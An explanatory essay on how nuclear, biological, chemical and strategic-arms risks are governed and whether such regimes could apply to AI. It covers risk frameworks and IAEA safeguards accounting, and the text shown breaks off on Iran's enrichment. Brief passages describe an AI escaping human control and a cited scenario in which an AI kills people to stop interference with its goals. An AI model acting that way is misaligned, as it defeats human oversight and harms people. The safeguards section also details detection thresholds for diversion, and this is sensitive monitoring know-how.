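# How nuclear, biological, chemical and major-war risks are governed, and whether the same methods can work for AI

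## What global catastrophic risks are and which treaties cover them

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a worldwide scale. Common man-made examples are nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control; natural ones include asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. There is no agreed minimum death toll, but the disaster must be both severe and global, and most historical disasters were not both. The Black Death may have killed a third of Europe's people, but it was not worldwide. The influenza pandemic of 1918 was worldwide and killed an estimated 3 to 6 percent of the world's population.

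An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's potential. A collapse from which civilisation never recovered would curtail it in this way, as would a permanent worldwide tyranny. Every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk, but most global catastrophes would leave survivors who could eventually rebuild.

It is often hard to tell whether a danger is existential or a global catastrophe that humanity could recover from. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be a global catastrophe by anyone's definition. Whether it would also be existential depends on how well the climate, harvests and surviving governments held up, and the astronomer Carl Sagan pointed out in 1983 that no experiment can settle that. The answer matters a good deal to researchers who rank risks, but it matters less for treaties,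 because an agreement that prevents a nuclear war is worth having whether or not the survivors could have recovered.

### A separate treaty for each weapon

No international body is responsible for global catastrophic risk as a whole. Governments dealt with each type of weapon separately, as they could reach agreement. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did cover chemical and biological weapons together, but it prohibited only their use. States could still develop and stockpile them, and several reserved the right to retaliate with them, so in practice the protocol was only a promise not to use them first. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, in a separate treaty. The Soviet Union and its allies opposed this until March 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature the next year. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not enter into force until 1997.

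Another treaty aims to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, and a series of agreements between Washington and Moscow limited the two largest arsenals.

| Treaty | What it bans or limits | In force | Parties | Institution | Type of checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Bars other states from acquiring nuclear weapons; commits the nuclear-weapon states to pursue disarmament | 5 March 1970 | 191 | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Accounting for nuclear material, and inspections |
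| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | Bans developing, producing, acquiring or stockpiling biological and toxin weapons | 26 March 1975 | 189 (May 2025) | Review conferences and a small support unit | No formal verification; states share information |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) | Bans developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons | 29 April 1997 | 193 | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Routine and short-notice inspections; supervised destruction |
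| US-Russian strategic arms treaties, most recently New START | New START: 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers on each side | START I: 5 December 1994. New START: 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026 | 2 | Bilateral Consultative Commission | Data exchanges, on-site inspections, satellites |

Some of these treaties have much stronger institutions than others. The IAEA, which verifies compliance with the NPT, was founded in 1957, before the treaty existed, and has its own membership of 178 states. The BWC has no comparable agency, and its annual budget was about $1.4 million in 2020.

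The United Nations Security Council is the nearest thing to a common authority. The IAEA can refer a state to it, and a party to the BWC can bring it a complaint about another party. In 2004 the Council also adopted Resolution 1540, which aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state groups. But each of the five permanent members, which are also the only nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises, can veto a decision, so the Council is least able to act against the countries with the most destructive weapons.

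New START, the last treaty in the table, lapsed in February 2026. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that this left the United States and Russia with no legally binding limits on the strategic weapons they deploy. The NPT is still in force. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* lists 191 parties and describes the treaty as under strain. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, after the United States insisted on language faulting Iran and Iran refused it, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. In November 2026, the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said that bills to leave the NPT were already on the parliament's register and that deputies would pass them quickly if the country's leadership so decided, according to the Russian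 newspaper Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*.

### The parts of a control regime

A regime is a treaty together with the institutions, rules and practices needed to put it into effect. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the purposes, powers, governance and breaches of the nuclear, chemical, biological and strategic arms regimes and one export-control arrangement. Their designs differ a great deal, but a complete regime has five parts, and each depends on the ones before it.

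A treaty begins by defining what it controls. New START, for instance, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. A definition is most useful when it includes a countable unit. For nuclear material, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount that might be enough to make one bomb.

The next step is the declaration, a party's formal statement of the materials, sites or activities it has. A state that joins the CWC tells the OPCW what chemical weapons and production plants it holds. This turns a general promise to comply into a specific claim that others can check.

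OPCW inspectors then visit the declared sites to check the declaration, and they watch the declared stockpiles being destroyed. Verification, the process by which parties gain confidence that others are keeping an agreement, can also be done without visits. Washington and Moscow also relied on their own satellites, part of what arms controllers call national technical means, and agreed not to interfere with each other's.

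Checking what a state has declared is easier than finding what it has left out, and inspectors have a weak record on the second task. Iran's secret nuclear work became public in 2002 because an opposition group exposed it, and IAEA inspections confirmed the violation only afterwards. Defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Under the CWC, one party can demand a challenge inspection of another's site to look for undeclared activity. Wasil and colleagues note that inspectors can set out within 12 hours of notification and that the state concerned has no right to refuse.

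A regime also restricts supply, to make it harder for a country or group to buy what it needs to make the weapon. Article III of the BWC forbids parties to transfer biological weapons, or the means of making them, to anyone. Groups of exporting countries add their own controls on sensitive goods.

Finally, treaties differ in what happens after a breach. The IAEA cannot punish states, but its board can report a state it finds in violation to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Countries in a two-country treaty have no outside body to turn to. After Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, for example, the United States responded by revoking the visas of Russian inspectors.

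Real regimes often lack one of these parts, and a regime can lose one while the others continue. After the 2023 suspension, both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, although inspections had stopped. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty's end, but *The Aftermath*, an analysis from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the offer didn't include verification. A limit without verification still has some value, but satellite images show only the number of missile silos, not how many warheads sit on each missile, so each side has to guess the other's warhead count, which the treaty was meant to limit. NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, warns that losing shared information and a regular channel for talks encourages both governments to plan for the worst case.

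Wasil and colleagues conclude from their comparison that robust inspection has been vital to the IAEA and the OPCW, and that its absence has undermined the BWC. The contrast is real, but five cases are too few to show that inspections alone explain it. Biological weapons may be harder to inspect for. The United States rejected one proposed verification scheme for the BWC partly because it feared exposing companies' proprietary information, a concern that comes from the nature of the industry as much as from any weakness in the treaty's drafting.

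### Dual-use and the general purpose criterion

Most of what the industry handles is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful uses. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, at higher enrichment, a bomb. A laboratory that grows a dangerous bacterium may be working on a vaccine against it. No government would sign a treaty banning everything that could contribute to a weapon, because the ban would close down a large part of medicine and energy production.

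Article I of the BWC bans any biological agent or toxin of a type, or in a quantity, that has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It names no specific agents or toxins, so whether one is banned depends on the purpose for which it is held. This rule is called the general purpose criterion, and the CWC also contains it.

Defining a weapon by its purpose keeps the treaty from going out of date. An organism engineered next year will be banned as soon as someone holds it as a weapon, with no need for an amendment. But this definition makes compliance harder to check. Inspectors can weigh and test a stock, but they have to infer its purpose from circumstances, such as whether it is far larger than any vaccine project would need. Defensive research makes this even harder, because a scientist who wants to protect soldiers from an agent may need to produce some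 of it first. New START avoided this problem because a nuclear warhead on a missile has only one purpose, so any dispute could be limited to the number of warheads.

### Why states accept limits on themselves

One reason governments accept limits on their weapons is reciprocity, where each side holds back only as long as the other does. Six days after New START expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within the treaty's limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed the above limits," according to Liang.

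Reciprocity works best between two roughly equal parties and gets harder with three unequal ones. American officials now want any new agreement to address the growth of China's arsenal. China's disarmament ambassador replied in February 2026 that his country would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage, and that the United States and Russia should make cuts first, given their special responsibilities.

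Fear of shared disaster also gives governments a reason to negotiate, though they still have to agree on what each will give up. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the declaration with helping to create the conditions for a 1987 treaty that eliminated a category of missiles and for the START I cuts of 1991. It may have helped. But when the leaders of the United States, China and Russia repeated the sentence after meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, they set no timeline for talks and made no commitment to reduce their arsenals.

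Some weapons are also easier to renounce because they have low military value. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme, which then cost 300 million dollars a year. He asked for nothing in return, so reciprocity cannot explain the decision. The usual explanation is that germs are slow and hard to aim, and added little for a country that already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet leadership evidently disagreed, since it signed the BWC in 1972 but kept a secret programme going until the Soviet Union had ended. Governments can judge a weapon's military value differently, so a treaty that depends on that value being low is vulnerable to any government that thinks it is higher.

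Membership can bring benefits too. The IAEA helps its members with peaceful nuclear energy, and the OPCW does the same for civilian chemistry.

At a summit in Britain in 2023, more than twenty countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI poses risks and that many of these risks call for international cooperation. Several researchers have since proposed AI agreements modelled on the regimes in the table. Those regimes were designed for uranium, nerve agents, microbes and missiles, which are physical things that an inspector could in principle go and examine. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is software. Its abilities come from training on data, its developers do not fully know in advance what those abilities will be, and a copy of the finished model works as well as the original. Whether methods designed for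 physical materials can work for such software is an open question.

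## How risk frameworks compare different catastrophes

A government that has to choose between funding warhead inspections, vaccine factories and AI safety research is comparing the dangers they address, even if it doesn't mean to. No weapons treaty provides a method for this comparison, but researchers have proposed several frameworks for making it explicit. Some rank disasters by how bad they would be and others trace how they happen, and the choice of framework affects which policies look worthwhile.

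### Scope and severity

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, sorts risks by scope and severity. Scope is how many people a disaster affects, from one person to all future generations, and severity is how badly it affects each of them. A fatal car crash is as severe as possible for the victim but very narrow in scope. Existential risks rank highest on both measures.

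On the book's website, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom then directed, gives two rough markers for a global catastrophe. A disaster that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage is too small, while one that kills 10 million people or does $10 trillion of damage counts. The second marker is a thousand times the first, and the two don't settle how to classify disasters that fall between them.

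The grid measures only how bad an outcome would be. *A New Typology of Risks* (Torres, 2015) explains that Bostrom and Ćirković calculate the size of a risk by multiplying the probability of an event by its consequences. A 1 percent chance of 10 million deaths is then as large a risk as the certainty of 100,000 deaths, which is why researchers spend so much time on unlikely disasters. But neither the grid nor the calculation shows how a disaster would come about. Nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and an AI that escapes control could all fall in the same corner of the grid, yet they call for very different policies.

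### How a disaster spreads and why it does damage

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) breaks each scenario into three components: the critical system that fails, how that failure spreads around the world, and the human failure to prevent or limit it. In the paper's asteroid example, dust from the impact blocks sunlight for long enough to ruin the food supply, the atmosphere carries the dust around the world, and nobody has the technology to deflect the asteroid.

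Avin and colleagues then placed eight scenarios in a table according to the systems they threaten and how they spread. Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars all threatened food by cutting off sunlight, although scientists dispute how large the effect of a nuclear war would be. A source of food that doesn't need sunlight would therefore help after any of the three, but someone who studied only nuclear war might think it a poor investment. Avin and colleagues add that this overlap doesn't settle priorities, because likelihood, effectiveness and cost matter too.

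Their table leaves out the third component because it would split every scenario into many smaller ones. A pandemic might begin because a government neglected to monitor farm animals for disease, or because a laboratory had an accident. Both kinds of pandemic could spread through the same airports and damage the same organs, but better monitoring of farm animals would prevent only the first.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, object that research on existential risk concentrates on single, dramatic triggers. They borrow a formula from disaster studies:

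Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard, and exposure is where the two meet. An earthquake is a hazard and badly built houses are a vulnerability, but there is exposure only if the houses are in an earthquake zone. Nobody has units for these three terms, so the formula combining them can't produce a number. It does show that a risk can be small even when the hazard is large, if either vulnerability or exposure is close to zero.

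Some vulnerabilities are deliberate. Liu and colleagues give the example of nuclear forces kept ready to launch on warning of an attack, although the warning systems can fail. A government that keeps its missiles ready in this way accepts some danger of accidental war in return for stronger deterrence. Warhead limits don't address this danger, since under New START a deployed warhead counted as one warhead whether its missile could be launched in minutes or in days.

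### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) classifies risks by where people could stop them. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. With an engineered virus, for example, a ban on making it is prevention, quarantine is response, and a remote settlement with its own food adds to resilience.

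Nuclear weapons can get past these defences in different ways. In one of the paper's scenarios, a false alarm starts a nuclear war and the survivors starve in the resulting winter. In another, a conventional war turns nuclear and civilisation never recovers, until a later disaster destroys what is left of it. Better warning systems would help with the false alarm but would do little about the escalating war. In the paper's AI scenario, a system learns unexpectedly fast and kills people so that they cannot interfere with its goals. Resilience may be weakest here, because an intelligent adversary, unlike a virus, can anticipate where survivors will hide.

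The three layers lead to a simple formula for the probability of extinction, *p*, from a given risk over a given period:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works.

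| Invented case | *c* | *g* | *e* | *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 10% | 20% | 1% | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) |
| Better prevention | 5% | 20% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Better resilience | 10% | 20% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Better response that weakens resilience | 10% | 10% | 2% | 0.02% |

Halving any one of *c*, *g* and *e* halves the risk of extinction, whatever the other two are. Equal cuts in percentage points, however, can have different effects. Cutting *c* by half a point, from 10 to 9.5 percent, lowers the risk by a twentieth, while cutting *e* by half a point, from 1 to 0.5 percent, halves it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which factor the available money could halve the most times.

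If a catastrophe is almost certain to get through one layer of defence, that layer is usually a bad place to start spending. A large asteroid impact, for example, would almost certainly cause global damage, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food for afterwards. Where all three layers have a decent chance of working, a large budget should cover all of them, because the cheap improvements in any one layer eventually run out. A small budget may do the most good in a single layer.

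The formula works even if the layers aren't independent, provided that *g* and *e* are estimated for a world in which the earlier defences have already failed. Suppose that good and bad relations between the major powers are equally likely, and that *c*, *g* and *e* are 5, 10 and 0.5 percent in the good case and 15, 30 and 1.5 percent in the bad case. It's easy to make the mistake of averaging each factor separately, which gives 10, 20 and 1 percent, and so a risk of 0.02 percent. The true risk is the average of the two products, 0.035 percent, which is nearly twice as high. Most catastrophes happen in the bad case, where the other defences are weak as well, so the correct values are 25 percent for *g* and 1.4 percent for *e*.

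Improving one layer can also damage another, as in the table's last row. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't model this, but they give the example of travel restrictions during a pandemic, which may slow research on a treatment. They also point to risk factors such as regional wars, which might never threaten extinction themselves but weaken many defences at once by making cooperation harder.

### The American government's assessment

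The United States has tried to make this kind of comparison through the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act, now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal emergency agency, to coordinate an assessment of these risks. They must report expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, giving likelihood and consequences separately, and explain what limits their ability to judge it. The Act defines existential risk as human extinction alone, so a permanent worldwide tyranny would not count.

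The department gave the analysis to a research centre that RAND, an American policy institute, runs for it. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each hazard, it summarises what is known about the likelihood and consequences, the factors behind the risk, and whether the risk will probably change in the next decade. It also compares the hazards qualitatively on how far the damage would reach and how good the evidence is. The researchers chose not to focus on probabilities, although the law called for estimates.

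| Hazard | Most serious consequences | Likelihood | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions killed directly and perhaps billions indirectly; extinction possible through ecological damage | Estimates for this century run from negligible to above 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Severe pandemic | Mass illness and death, with economic and social disruption | Human behaviour raises it; science may reduce the severity | Strong that natural pandemics will increase; little on accidents or engineered pathogens |
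| AI | Worsens other catastrophic risks; could destabilise society or disempower humanity | Deeply uncertain, and dependent on human decisions | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues conclude that global catastrophic risk has been rising overall and will probably keep rising over the next decade. They attribute the increase to human activity and expect the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay level or fall. For AI, they found the uncertainty too large to judge the size of any change with confidence.

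They also list possible countermeasures for each hazard. Against nuclear war, for example, they suggest stockpiling food and medical supplies to help with recovery. For AI they mark response and recovery as "not applicable", because nobody knows what form the disaster would take. That seems too strong, since they expect AI to worsen the risk of pandemics and nuclear war, and food and medicine would be just as useful after those disasters if AI had contributed to them.

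RAND announced the assessment in October 2024 in its newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*, ten months after the law's deadline for a report to Congress. It has also published a survey-based companion, *U.S. Adults’ Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards*. The reporting duty was still in force in September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Report Required*, an unofficial compilation of the statute. It applies only once every ten years, so the next deadline is December 2033. A ten-year interval is much too long for AI, though it may suit supervolcanoes.

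### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, estimated the risks of global catastrophe and human extinction and argued about them for months. The median specialist gave a 20 percent chance that some catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9 percent. For extinction, the medians were 6 percent and 1 percent, respectively.

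The two groups also ranked the dangers differently. Specialists in each field put the chance of such a catastrophe at 12 percent for AI and 8 percent for nuclear war, while superforecasters put it at about 2 percent for AI and 4 percent for nuclear war. The specialists' figures are harder to compare with each other, because AI researchers made the AI estimate and nuclear experts made the nuclear one. All these estimates predate the release of ChatGPT.

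It is fair to question how useful such figures are. Nobody has a record of accurately forecasting the end of civilisation, and an estimated probability of nuclear war that ranges from negligible to above 80 percent could justify almost any policy. Liu and colleagues list overconfidence in our ability to foresee risks as itself a vulnerability, because common methods underestimate extreme events.

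The usual reply is that governments still compare risks when they refuse to estimate them. Attention and money are limited, as the Future of Humanity Institute points out, and a government that spends nothing on pandemics has in effect decided that they matter less than what it does fund. An explicit estimate at least lets other people challenge that decision.

I wouldn't go much further than that reply does: the figures are good enough for some comparisons and too weak for others.

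Willis and colleagues estimate that a three-kilometre asteroid strikes about once in ten million years, which is a chance of about 1 in 100,000 per century. Even if the superforecasters' 4 percent estimate for nuclear war is a hundred times too high, nuclear war is still more likely than such a strike. The two groups disagree about whether an AI catastrophe or nuclear war is more likely, so their estimates can't settle that comparison.

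Some decisions don't require an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. A measure that halves the chance of a nuclear false alarm is an improvement whether that chance is high or low, although it might still cost too much. Governments negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention without first agreeing on how likely nuclear or biological war was.

### What treaties by weapon leave out

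In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' framework, the weapons treaties belong almost entirely to the prevention layer. The BWC and the CWC promise help to a party under attack, but none of the treaties provides for feeding the world after a nuclear war.

This is a less serious failing than it may seem, because a country can store grain or build vaccine factories without anyone else's agreement, whereas it gives up a weapon much more readily if its rivals do the same. Resilience does need cooperation when a disaster ruins harvests everywhere, because countries that import food would depend on exporters continuing to sell it. The American Act addresses this only from a national perspective, by requiring a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe, including partnerships with allies to supply relief goods.

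Interactions between hazards are harder to manage one country at a time. Willis and colleagues list them as one of four factors that drive changes in overall risk, along with technological change, the maturity of global governance and failures of human development. Liu and colleagues describe how a single AI surveillance system could reduce one risk while increasing another. It might help the authorities catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it might also reveal nuclear forces that had been safe because they were hidden. A state that feared losing those forces would have more reason to use them early. The Biological Weapons Convention has no rules about this nuclear risk, and New START did not cover surveillance software.

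Combining everything in one treaty would probably be worse. The BWC entered into force 22 years before the CWC, and a joint treaty might have delayed the ban on biological weapons by that long. A more modest remedy would be for the separate institutions to check how a measure against one hazard affects the others before adopting it.

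## Nuclear material: the bargain, the accounts and the inspections

Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, and only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. A country that wants either material therefore has to build large plants to produce it. These plants and their output are easier to find and measure than finished bombs, and international control has concentrated on them since 1946. Governments first discussed owning the plants jointly, and later compromised on inspecting plants that each country owns.

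### From joint ownership to inspection

The US State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in March 1946. The report rejected any system that relied on inspection alone, arguing that countries running their own enrichment plants would always be too close to a bomb for inspectors to give much warning. That June the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. Both texts proposed that nations surrender the technology to an international organisation, which would control the raw materials and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities (Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*).

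Baruch added conditions that the Soviet Union disliked. No government could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would keep its bombs until the new system was working. Moscow wanted the Americans to destroy them first. Among the works Hatz reviews, Zaidi and Dafoe blame the plan's failure on Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics, while Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The terms support Boudreaux and colleagues, since Moscow would have given up its bomb project in return for a promise that the Americans would give up their bombs later. Fairer terms might still not have saved the plan, because Stalin's project was already under way and his country was closed to outsiders.

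By 1953 the Soviet Union had its own bomb, and President Eisenhower made a more modest proposal, "Atoms for Peace". A new agency would share civilian nuclear technology and try to prevent the spread of weapons. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, argues that Eisenhower also wanted to turn public attention away from the military atom and to shape the emerging world order. The agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957. In her account, states adopted the controls they were willing to agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

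The NPT, in force since 1970, added a bargain. Countries that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 gave up the right to acquire one and agreed to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return, they were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five countries that already had the bomb agreed to negotiate disarmament. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, the bargain became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both had an interest in stopping further spread.

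Inspections are very one-sided. The five nuclear-weapon states accept them only under voluntary agreements. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA could vouch that year only for material in "selected facilities" in those countries, and the agreements let a government withdraw material from safeguards. The NPT sets no deadline or numerical target for disarmament, and no inspectors check progress towards it. Countries without nuclear weapons have complained about this for decades, which is one reason review conferences are so difficult.

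### Correct declarations and complete declarations

The standard agreement between the IAEA and a non-nuclear state is known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. It applies safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection, to all nuclear material in all of the state's peaceful nuclear activities. The IAEA has to check separately that the state's declaration is correct, meaning the amounts in it are right, and that it is complete, meaning it leaves nothing out.

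For two decades, inspectors mainly checked whether states' declarations were correct. Iraq was a party to the NPT, and inspectors regularly confirmed that its declared material was in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, the site where inspectors had been checking Iraq's declared fuel.

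Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat the years before 1991 as a separate stage in the history of safeguards. The agency already had a legal duty to ensure that safeguards covered all of a state's material, but it lacked the tools to do so. In 1993 it started a programme, known as 93+2, that separated possible improvements it could make under existing agreements from those that required states to grant it new powers. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 set out these new powers.

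A state that accepts the protocol has to report much more, including its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research and its manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can also visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material. They often take swipe samples there by wiping surfaces with ultraclean cotton, which a laboratory searches for particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The isotopes in a single particle can show how far somebody enriched the uranium. A stray particle could lead to a false accusation, so the inspectors may first swipe their own hands and clothing.

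The protocol is voluntary. According to early 2020s figures on Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website, the IAEA concluded for 72 countries that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It was still evaluating whether another 60 had left anything undeclared, and 45 had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in force. For the latter two groups, 105 countries in all, the agency vouched only for the material they had declared.

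Even the stronger conclusion means only that inspectors examined the whole country and found no sign of hidden work. Inspectors can take swipe samples from a building they have reason to suspect, but the IAEA's board has to approve the method before they can collect air, water and soil samples across a wide area to look for unknown sites.

### How safeguards work, step by step

A state first declares the design of each nuclear facility, what material it will hold and how the material will move through it. Inspectors visit to check that the building matches the declared design. They then divide the facility into "material balance areas", zones in which the operator can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. The operator records each change and takes a physical inventory from time to time. The government forwards the results to the IAEA, and inspectors compare them with the plant's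 records.

Next they measure the material itself. At a power reactor they mostly count it, because the fuel comes in assemblies with serial numbers. Spent fuel under water gives off a faint blue glow, which inspectors can check through a special viewer to tell real fuel from other objects. When the material is a powder or a liquid, they weigh containers, measure the radiation and send small samples to the agency's laboratories near Vienna.

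Inspectors can't measure everything, so they choose containers at random. Suppose a store holds 100 drums with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and somebody empties four of them to get 8 kg. Inspectors who check 20 drums have about a 60 percent chance of finding at least one empty one. If the thief instead took 80 grams from every drum, any drum the inspectors picked would be short, but by only 4 percent, so they would need a precise measurement to notice. Inspectors therefore combine quick checks of many containers with laboratory analysis of a few.

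Between visits, seals and cameras preserve what the agency calls continuity of knowledge. A seal shows if someone has opened a container but does not prevent them from doing so. Some seals contain a loop of optical fibre and record the time of every opening. Cameras monitor storage halls, and radiation detectors at the doors register material going past. If a seal is broken, inspectors have to measure the contents again to find out whether anything is missing.

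The last step is a conclusion about the country as a whole. Analysts map the plausible routes by which it could obtain enough material for a bomb, and plan inspections to cover them. One such route is to divert declared spent fuel, reprocess it secretly at a declared plant and turn the plutonium into metal somewhere else. The plan also depends on six factors, including the country's nuclear industry, its legal agreements and how well it cooperates, but analysts are not allowed to consider whether they think its government wants a bomb. That restriction helps the agency defend itself against charges of political bias, but it also means that some inspection effort goes to countries that almost nobody suspects.

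### How much material matters, and how quickly

The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the quantities used in these accounts and inspections. A significant quantity is roughly enough material for one bomb. It allows for losses in manufacturing, so it differs from the minimum that will sustain a chain reaction. The glossary also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb.

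| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make metal parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from pure compounds; 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Low-enriched and natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The agency's traditional timeliness goals follow this order. Inspectors should be able to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. A state could finish the metal parts in less than the one month allowed for detection. That may be tolerable, because the estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else in the weapon. But a state that had done so could have a bomb before the inspectors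 noticed the loss.

### The material balance

For each area of a plant, inspectors calculate a figure known as material unaccounted for:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material should be zero in a store of sealed, numbered items, but it almost never is in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to the inside of pipes.

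Suppose a plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from spent fuel, which is roughly what Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to do. It begins the year with 500 kg, adds 8,000, ships out 7,900 and counts 560 at the end:

500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 560 = 40 kg

The accounts show 40 kg of plutonium missing, or five bombs' worth. A gap of this size is normal for an honest operator, because the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of 1 percent at this type of plant. On 8,000 kg, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

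The 80 kg is a standard deviation. If the errors follow a normal distribution and inspectors accept a false alarm in 5 percent of years without theft, they should raise the alarm when the gap exceeds about 132 kg. Stealing one significant quantity would then raise the chance of an alarm from 5 percent to about 6 percent. The chance of detection would reach 95 percent only if a thief took about 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs.

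Material is much easier to account for at other plants. A factory that makes reactor fuel from 500 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 percent handles 20,000 kg of uranium-235 a year. The expected uncertainty is 0.3 percent, or 60 kg, which is less than one significant quantity of low-enriched uranium. The accounts are weakest at plants that handle plutonium in bulk, and plutonium is also the material a state could make into a bomb fastest.

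One remedy is to close the accounts more often, which the agency calls near-real-time accountancy. If the plant in the example did so every month, each balance would cover about 667 kg, and an error of 1 percent would be under 7 kg. The theft of 8 kg in one month would then have about a one in three chance of setting off the alarm. These figures are optimistic, because the operator has to estimate the plutonium still inside the machinery. Testing more often also produces more false alarms. With twelve tests a year, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a plant with no material missing has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm a year.

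Monthly accounts are less likely to detect a thief who takes 700 grams a month. Inspectors can add up the monthly gaps, and if the measurement errors are independent, the uncertainty over a year is about 23 kg. But a scale that reads slightly wrong in January will probably be wrong in the same direction in February. If all the errors persist in this way, the uncertainty over a year is back at 80 kg.

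This is why the agency also relies on containment, meaning walls, sealed containers and a small number of watched exits. A detector at a doorway only has to register a few kilograms going past, rather than weigh 8,000 kg to within a tenth of a percent. If the equipment fails in a store of numbered items, inspectors can recount them and be sure again. But in a large plutonium plant, a new measurement has the same uncertainty that the cameras and detectors were meant to make up for.

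### Iran: an account that inspectors can no longer check

Until June 2025 the IAEA carried out inspections in Iran almost daily, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The agency's last estimate of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, is therefore fairly exact. That stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities of 25 kg each.

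Weapons usually need uranium enriched to about 90 percent, but most of that work was already done at 60 percent. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Reaching 60 percent means removing about 988 of the other 993, and reaching 90 percent means removing only about 4 more.

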